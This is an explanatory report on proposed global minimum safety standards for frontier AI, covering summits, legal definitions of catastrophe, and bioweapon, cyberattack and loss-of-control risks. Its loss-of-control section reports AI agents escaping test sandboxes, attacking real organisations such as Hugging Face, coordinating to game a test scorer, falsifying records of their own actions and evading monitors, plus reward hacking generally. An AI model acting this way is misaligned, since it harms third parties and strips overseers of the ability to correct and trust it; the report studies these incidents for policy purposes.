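# Global minimum safety standards for AI as a way to prevent unprecedented disasters

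## What a global minimum safety standard for AI is

A global minimum safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of safety requirements that every developer would have to meet, whichever country it works in. Countries could set stricter requirements. Supporters want a global standard because they think the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm that would cross borders. Catastrophic harm here means mass death or very large economic damage from one event or a connected series of events. No such standard is in force, but in the second half of 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, the British prime minister and more than thirty governments asked for something close to it.

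Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on minimum safety requirements for airliners through a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization. For example, an airliner must be able to keep flying safely if an engine fails during take-off. The country that registers the aircraft issues a certificate, and other countries must accept it if the rules behind it meet the agreed minimum. Any country may set stricter rules for its own manufacturers. If its rules fall below the minimum, other countries can refuse its aircraft, which gives it a practical reason to comply. The comparison with AI is limited because aviation regulators had a long record of accidents to learn from, and the record for advanced AI is short.

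People use the word "standard" loosely in this debate, but a minimum standard is different from full harmonisation, which would give every country the same rules and leave none free to adopt stricter ones. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded close to proposing harmonisation in September 2026, when he promised work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described a looser aim to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, which was to make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". A minimum standard would also let national rules differ, as long as none fell below the minimum.

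A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI, whatever safeguards are in place. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants one for weapons that choose and kill people without a human decision. A minimum standard instead lets a developer go ahead once it has met certain conditions. But if the condition for releasing a dangerous model is a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, the standard in effect bans the release until somebody does.

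A voluntary pledge binds only those who choose to sign it, and usually only loosely. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III and representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic presented ten principles for responsible AI, including that humans must always be in control, according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. In September, American executives had signed another agreement with President Donald Trump, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described as mainly self-regulation. A company that departs from pledges like these may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law.

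Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards. ISO's standard 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires it. Technical standards can also support legal ones. A legal minimum might require a developer to test for a dangerous ability, and a technical standard could specify how to run the test so that two laboratories get comparable results.

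### Frontier models and the few companies that build them

Most proposals for a minimum standard concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A model that counts as frontier this year may not next year. For that reason, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI by what it can do rather than by a fixed model size or amount of training computation. Their definition also includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little human involvement. A definition based on capability stays current as the technology changes, but it is harder to write into law than a number.

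The core of a frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically. In the first stage, computers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, and often images and code, making it predict the next piece and adjusting the parameters slightly after each error. In the second stage, developers reward the network for following instructions, giving answers that people prefer and solving problems with checkable solutions. Developers don't specify the resulting abilities one by one, so they discover much of what a model can do only by trying it.

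Testing is therefore central to the proposals. In a capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. In red teaming, they look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. The developer then usually offers the model through an app or a paid API but keeps it on computers it controls, which lets the developer watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

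AI systems can also be dangerous before they are released. According to The Indian Express, Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems after escaping their testing environment. A minimum standard that applied only from release would not have covered that incident.

Very few organisations do this work. Frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China, said Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired a UN meeting on AI, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. A rule that applied to these few companies would cover most frontier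 development, but it would miss a large part if either country stayed out. Gill cautions against looking only at these companies. He told Goldberg that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, and many of the governments he works with will never host a frontier developer.

### What an AI security institute does

An AI security institute is a government body that tests frontier models; several countries call theirs a safety institute. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Typically, a developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes before release. Researchers at the institute test what the model can do in fields such as hacking and how well its safeguards hold, then report the results to the company and the government. Some institutes also develop test methods that others can use. The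 British one published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to run.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models, but it does not license them and cannot stop a release. The website that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. Its access to models depends largely on the companies' goodwill, and as late as April 2024 many companies had not let it see their most advanced models before release. The European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network, has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, run evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

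The institutes also differ in size and purpose. Japan's has about 23 staff, and Canada's has 50 million Canadian dollars to spend over five years. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute and gave it the further job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In Britain, by contrast, Burnham has offered his institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

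Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Countries outside the sample may well have less capacity. Weak technical evaluation would immediately hamper a global minimum that relied on each government to do its own testing.

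### From Bletchley to Manchester

The idea of a common minimum standard has developed through a series of AI summits that began in Britain and, more recently, through meetings at the United Nations.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The participating countries, China and the United States among them, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to give priority to identifying safety risks of shared concern.
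- May 2024, Seoul. Ten governments and the EU adopted a declaration on making their AI rules work together and agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, while leading developers made voluntary safety commitments.
- February 2025, Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement of the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued for "pro-growth AI policies" over safety.
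- February 2026, New Delhi. India hosted the AI Impact Summit. The word "safety", which Britain had put in the name of the first meeting, had not appeared in the name of any later one.
- July 2026, Geneva. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, and a second will follow in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Days earlier a 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly had created in 2025, had published its first report. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.
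- 23 September 2026, New York. France convened the UN Security Council on AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, both asked for international cooperation, and China's ambassador called for countries to work more closely together.
- 23 November 2026, Bridgetown. At a summit that the UN and Barbados hosted together, Guterres called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He asked governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
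- November 2027, Manchester. Britain, which holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the leaders' summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27 and 28 November.

Political interest has grown quickly. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries raised AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, against about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Speeches are easy to make, however, and none of these meetings has produced a rule that a developer must obey.

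### No binding minimum, and three positions

As of December 2026, no binding global minimum exists. Some developers face binding rules at home or in a large market such as the EU, but nothing obliges every country to hold its developers to the same requirements. The UN proposal in its present form would not create a common minimum in the strict sense, even if governments accepted all of it. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill explained that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation and would give countries a structure for building their own safety arrangements, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

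The first of the three main positions is that there should be a global minimum safety standard for AI. Its clearest official statement is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable countries to check that others keep their agreements, and call states together when a model crosses a set level of capability.

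Twenty-two leaders signed the call at first, and by November it had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. It also noted that the call is not binding and leaves governments to negotiate the technical thresholds.

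The second position is that each country should make its own rules. The American government holds it most firmly. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejects any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His disagreement with Guterres is narrower than that language suggests. Guterres also called national action "essential", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). They disagree about whether national rules should have any basis that all countries share.

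People who hold the third position think a minimum standard would be too weak, and they want governments to halt or ban the development of the most powerful systems. *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, a post from the Business and Human Rights Centre, states this position in its title. Some people's views fall between these positions. Amodei, for example, has proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, which would go further than most versions of a minimum standard but stop well short of a ban.

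## The disasters these standards are meant to prevent

Supporters of a minimum standard often call the disasters they fear unprecedented. Three accidents from the 1970s and 1980s help give that word a measurable meaning.

The Banqiao Dam in central China collapsed in August 1975, after a typhoon dropped roughly a year's rain in a few days. Some sixty other dams failed in the same storm. By a commonly cited count, about 26,000 people drowned and about 145,000 more died in the famine and epidemics that followed, and some estimates of the total exceed 200,000. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas overnight. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, other estimates run above 15,000, and the Indian government later counted more than half a million injuries. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April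 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. A group of UN agencies and governments projected in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Belarus alone put its economic losses over thirty years at $235 billion.

Compared with these accidents, an AI disaster would be unprecedented if it killed more than about 200,000 people or caused more than several hundred billion dollars in damage, whether in one event or a connected series. This threshold is rough and compares AI only with sudden failures of technology. Wars, natural pandemics and slower harms such as air pollution have all killed far more people.

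### What the law counts as catastrophic

Legislators have set a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information the model provides if anyone could find it in similar form elsewhere.

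The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

Bhopal's confirmed deaths alone were about 75 times California's threshold. Chernobyl would also have qualified because 134 people had acute radiation sickness and the damage far exceeded a billion dollars, although its early deaths alone would not have been enough. An AI incident could therefore be legally catastrophic and still be much smaller than the industrial accidents people remember. The low threshold makes sense because the safeguards that stop a model from helping to kill 60 people are largely the ones that would stop it from helping to kill 60,000, and a regulator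 who waited for the larger event would be too late to prevent it.

The European Union's AI Act uses the concept of "systemic risk" rather than a casualty figure. This means roughly a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, requires every signatory to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's list overlaps with the first three almost exactly.

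### Why AI could do more damage than a dam or a reactor

A flaw in a widely used AI model is present in every copy, so unlike a badly built dam, which threatens the valley below it, it can cause harm in many places at once. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on several continents in the same morning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI guided by more than 100 experts, found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Most of them relied on a handful of models. Centralisation does have an advantage, because a developer that runs its own model can correct all the copies at once.

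AI systems also act faster than the people meant to supervise them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Chernobyl's operators also had little time, but the authorities then had days to evacuate people, though they used that time badly.

Distance gives less protection than it did in the earlier cases. The Banqiao flood and the Bhopal gas stayed within one region. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden, where a nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. Software and infectious diseases travel further than fallout and don't weaken as they spread.

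Some of the harm would also be impossible to undo. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread or model parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

These features make a very large disaster possible but not necessarily likely, and experts' estimates of the likelihood differ enormously. Unlike a reservoir, which holds the energy that will kill people if its dam breaks, an AI model can do physical harm only through people, laboratories, computers or machines. Each of these is a point where something can fail or somebody can intervene. The case for a minimum standard therefore depends on how many of these points would already stop a disaster.

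### Biological and chemical weapons

The feared sequence begins with a person or group that wants to kill many people but does not know how. An AI model helps them choose a pathogen or poison and plan how to get it. It then helps with the laboratory work, especially with working out why an experiment has failed. They produce enough of the agent, keep it potent and release it. If the agent is contagious, it spreads beyond the place of release and health services fail to contain it.

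Biological weapons can kill more people than chemical weapons because a pathogen can spread from person to person. The toll of a chemical weapon depends on the quantity released, and the Bhopal disaster took 40 tonnes of gas in a crowded city. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A biological attack is therefore the clearest way AI could contribute to a disaster worse than Banqiao.

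Lack of practical skill has been the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to make them in the early 1990s and failed. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped. Much of the knowledge its scientists lacked is seldom written down, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope or which step in a procedure usually goes wrong. The worry is that AI might supply this knowledge by giving expert advice at any hour, for as long as someone needs it.

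Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which similar people do the same task, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. In an early trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 biologists and students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Those with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports how the company tested the model, described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stronger safeguards, and released it with those safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also added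 protections that year because testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. The best evidence on the laboratory part comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely,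 but the range of uncertainty included both no effect and more than a doubling.

That result should reassure people about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about anything else. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect on completing it. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who need less help and could do more with it. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones.

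AI tools built for biology are a concern as well as general-purpose models. Some design proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect a virus, and several are open-weight. Developers can try to make such a tool safer by removing data on dangerous viruses before training it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that this filtering works for open-weight protein models and does little damage to their other uses, but that the protection may not last if somebody trains the model further. Anyone who downloads the model can do that, so a rule that required only filtering would give limited protection.

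### Attacks on critical infrastructure

An attack of this kind starts with a software weakness that a model finds or already has information about. The attacker uses it to enter an organisation's office network, then moves from machine to machine until it has an administrator's powers. It then crosses to the operational technology, the separate computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines or railway signals, and does damage that staff cannot quickly repair. For a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, the outage would have to last long enough, or hit enough places at once, for people to die from a lack of power, clean water or hospital care.

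People have done most of this without AI. Hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. That is ten times the property damage threshold in California's law. Western governments attributed NotPetya to Russia's military. Both attacks needed skilled teams with months to prepare. AI could reduce the skill and time such attacks require, putting them within reach of many more people.

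AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for the model to discover. It imitated the network of a company doing sensitive research, with modern protections, and the model had to gain administrative control of the research section.

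Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its previous ranges.

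The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, and AISI listed them:

- OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- An error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords.
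- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

Zero Energy was also an office network, with no physical machinery behind it. The closest AISI has come to testing an attack on infrastructure is an earlier range called Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it in April 2026, the model got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is small and has no defenders, so completing it is still far from disabling a power station. But the office part of the network had stopped the first version, and the Astra models got through a much harder office network on Zero Energy in every attempt.

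GPT-6 Astra had less success in a second evaluator's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its own risk framework.

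Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their networks, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. But he told organisations not to read the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected network, Help Net Security reported.

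For now, safeguards on the public versions of these models keep most attackers from using this ability. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections than the version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That protection may not last long. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable with Astra during 2027, and anyone who downloads one will be able to remove its safeguards. His forecast assumes that the gap stays about the same, but AISI had warned earlier in the year that its measurements couldn't show whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

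Real attacks have so far done much less damage than the scenario requires. In late November an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. TRT Haber reported that on the fifth day millions of claimants still couldn't reach many of its online services. The government had not said who was responsible, and the reports don't make clear how much of the work the AI did. Losing access to a benefits website for a week can be a serious hardship, but it falls far short of a catastrophe as the Californian law defines one, unless the eventual cost proves very large.

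### Loss of control

Unlike the two scenarios above, loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. It occurs when an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it.

The sequence starts in training, when developers reward a model for results and it learns to get the reward in ways they didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. An early, harmless example is a program that learned to drive a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The developers then give a much more capable model tools, access to computers and long tasks to do alone, and it breaks rules to finish the tasks. Monitoring misses this or detects it late. The system gets hold of passwords, money or computing power, or copies itself to machines that its developer doesn't control, and people can no longer switch it off. This could lead to any of the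 harms already described, or to one nobody has thought of.

Recursive self-improvement would make every stage harder to manage. If AI systems did most of the work to build their successors, abilities could grow faster than people could test them, and a model might pass on a hidden fault. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, possibly because AI contributes to AI research. OpenAI includes self-improvement among the dangerous abilities it tracks.

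Until the summer of 2026, the evidence for the early stages came mostly from laboratory experiments. Then several developers found that their models had attacked real organisations.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know whose system it was. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords and keys, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Its engineers used AI to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender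 from an attacker. The engineers then used an open-weight Chinese model.

The intruders were OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills. The company was testing several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, on computers that were supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these exercises seldom gave up. They found flaws in the software that OpenAI used to supply them with programs, and through it they reached the internet and one another.

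From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold material about the test. OpenAI later established that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. Two days later, a security alert revealed agents operating inside OpenAI's network. Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

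OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity knocked the affected software out of service, the company repaired it in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

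Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some acted as coordinators and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. Many wrote in their reasoning that the activity was outside the task or wrong, but carried on.

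Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their exercises. Hugging Face also concluded that they were trying to cheat on the test, in a later timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents mainly wanted details of the automatic scorer, which they believed was checking how they had obtained their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

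Nobody told the agents to attack anyone, and they defeated the controls meant to contain them, which makes this the clearest real example so far of the early stages of loss of control. The later stages didn't happen. OpenAI ended the runs, locked away the research model's parameters and stopped all use of the model by 25 July. The company reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents were pursuing a test score, and Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, in the reasoning they read.

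The attack on Hugging Face was already dying down by 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew about it and could respond, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the agents had learned nothing useful about the scorer from the break-in. Agents had also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which people depend on to correct an AI system. About 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained small falsifications. By 19 July, agents had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nothing suggests that these agents tried to influence any training, but such access would matter much more in a company where AI systems were training their successors.

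#### Anthropic's four incidents

After news of the OpenAI incident, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July. It later disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. Anthropic came across the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

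In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the situation from the same point.

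Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it revised that view in September. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and when researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, it still continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no aim beyond the exercise, so its incidents were milder than OpenAI's in those respects.

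Most important for a minimum standard, Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. In a reconstruction of the incident, newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the reconstruction, unlike the original incident, was a simulation.

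While comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, government testers at AISI also discovered that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI's later investigation again concerned Mythos 5. In September, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. So this kind of misbehaviour isn't declining steadily as models improve, even if Anthropic's newest models show less of it.

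All these incidents took place during hacking tests, with the usual safeguards off, and the models had instructions to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Nobody died, and no company has reported damage approaching a billion dollars. None of the models was building a successor, so the incidents are not evidence that recursive self-improvement is under way. But the harm came from the testing, so a minimum standard that required more testing without requiring secure test environments could add to the danger.

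### The two international scientific reports

Governments have commissioned two scientific assessments of these risks. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and its second edition came out in February 2026. In it, Bengio and colleagues conclude that some of the risks are already causing documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. They found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks. They add that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

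The report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The report recommends no policy, so people who cite it in favour of a minimum standard are drawing their own conclusion. Parts of it have dated quickly. In February it described AI agents that could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Ten months later GPT-6.2 Astra was doing original security research alone for fifteen hours at a stretch, although the two figures measure different things.

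The UN panel's first report came out five months later. Bengio said at the time that science can offer no guarantee against catastrophic harm, which doesn't mean that a catastrophe is probable. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the two reports should count for less than agreement between unconnected ones. But both bodies include experts from many countries, so their shared findings carry more weight than one scientist's opinion would.

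### Harms that minimum standards usually leave out

Public appeals often cover much more than weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and organisations supported in September 2025, warned of engineered pandemics but also of mass unemployment, widespread disinformation and the large-scale manipulation of people, including children. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement against superintelligence, which warned that people could lose their economic role, freedom and power.

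Few proposals for a minimum standard include these harms, even though mass unemployment could affect more people than any of the accidents at the start of this section. A minimum standard requires a developer to test a model for some property and hold it back if the result is bad, which is difficult to do for these harms.

Unemployment doesn't fit that procedure. A model that puts accountants out of work may be working safely and as its developer promised. Governments can respond with taxes, benefits and training, and countries have good reasons to choose different responses.

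Manipulation fits these standards a little better. Researchers can test whether a model persuades people, and Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. But these experiments measure the effect on individual readers, while the feared harm is to an election or to public trust. That harm would build up over months from many sources. Governments also disagree sharply about which kinds of political persuasion are legitimate. The main exception is the EU's Code of Practice, which treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but this was easier for 27 democracies to agree on than it would be for the UN's members.

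Minimum standards offer little protection against concentration of power, in which a company's leaders or a government could use AI to escape the control of courts and voters. The model they used might pass every safety test and obey every instruction. The standards make developers responsible for controlling their models and governments responsible for supervising developers, but in this case the developer or the government is the danger. California's definition of catastrophic risk also expressly excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

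## The case for one minimum standard in every country

Supporters of a global minimum argue mainly from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their argument has four premises:

1. The worst harms would cross borders, so a country cannot protect itself by regulating only its own developers.
2. The least careful developer sets much of the total risk, so extra care by the others does little to reduce it.
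3. Competition punishes caution. A developer that slows down to make a model safer can lose customers, investors and staff to rivals that don't.
4. Only a rule that binds all the rivals removes this penalty for being careful.

If all four premises are true, there is a good case for every country to hold its developers to the same minimum. Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence could disprove any of them. Premise 4 follows partly from the logic of competition, but the word "only" makes it empirical too, because insurance, lawsuits or customer pressure might also make caution profitable.

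### Harm that crosses borders

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, The Indian Express reported. The harm seems to have been small, but Australia could not have prevented the intrusion by regulating Australian developers.

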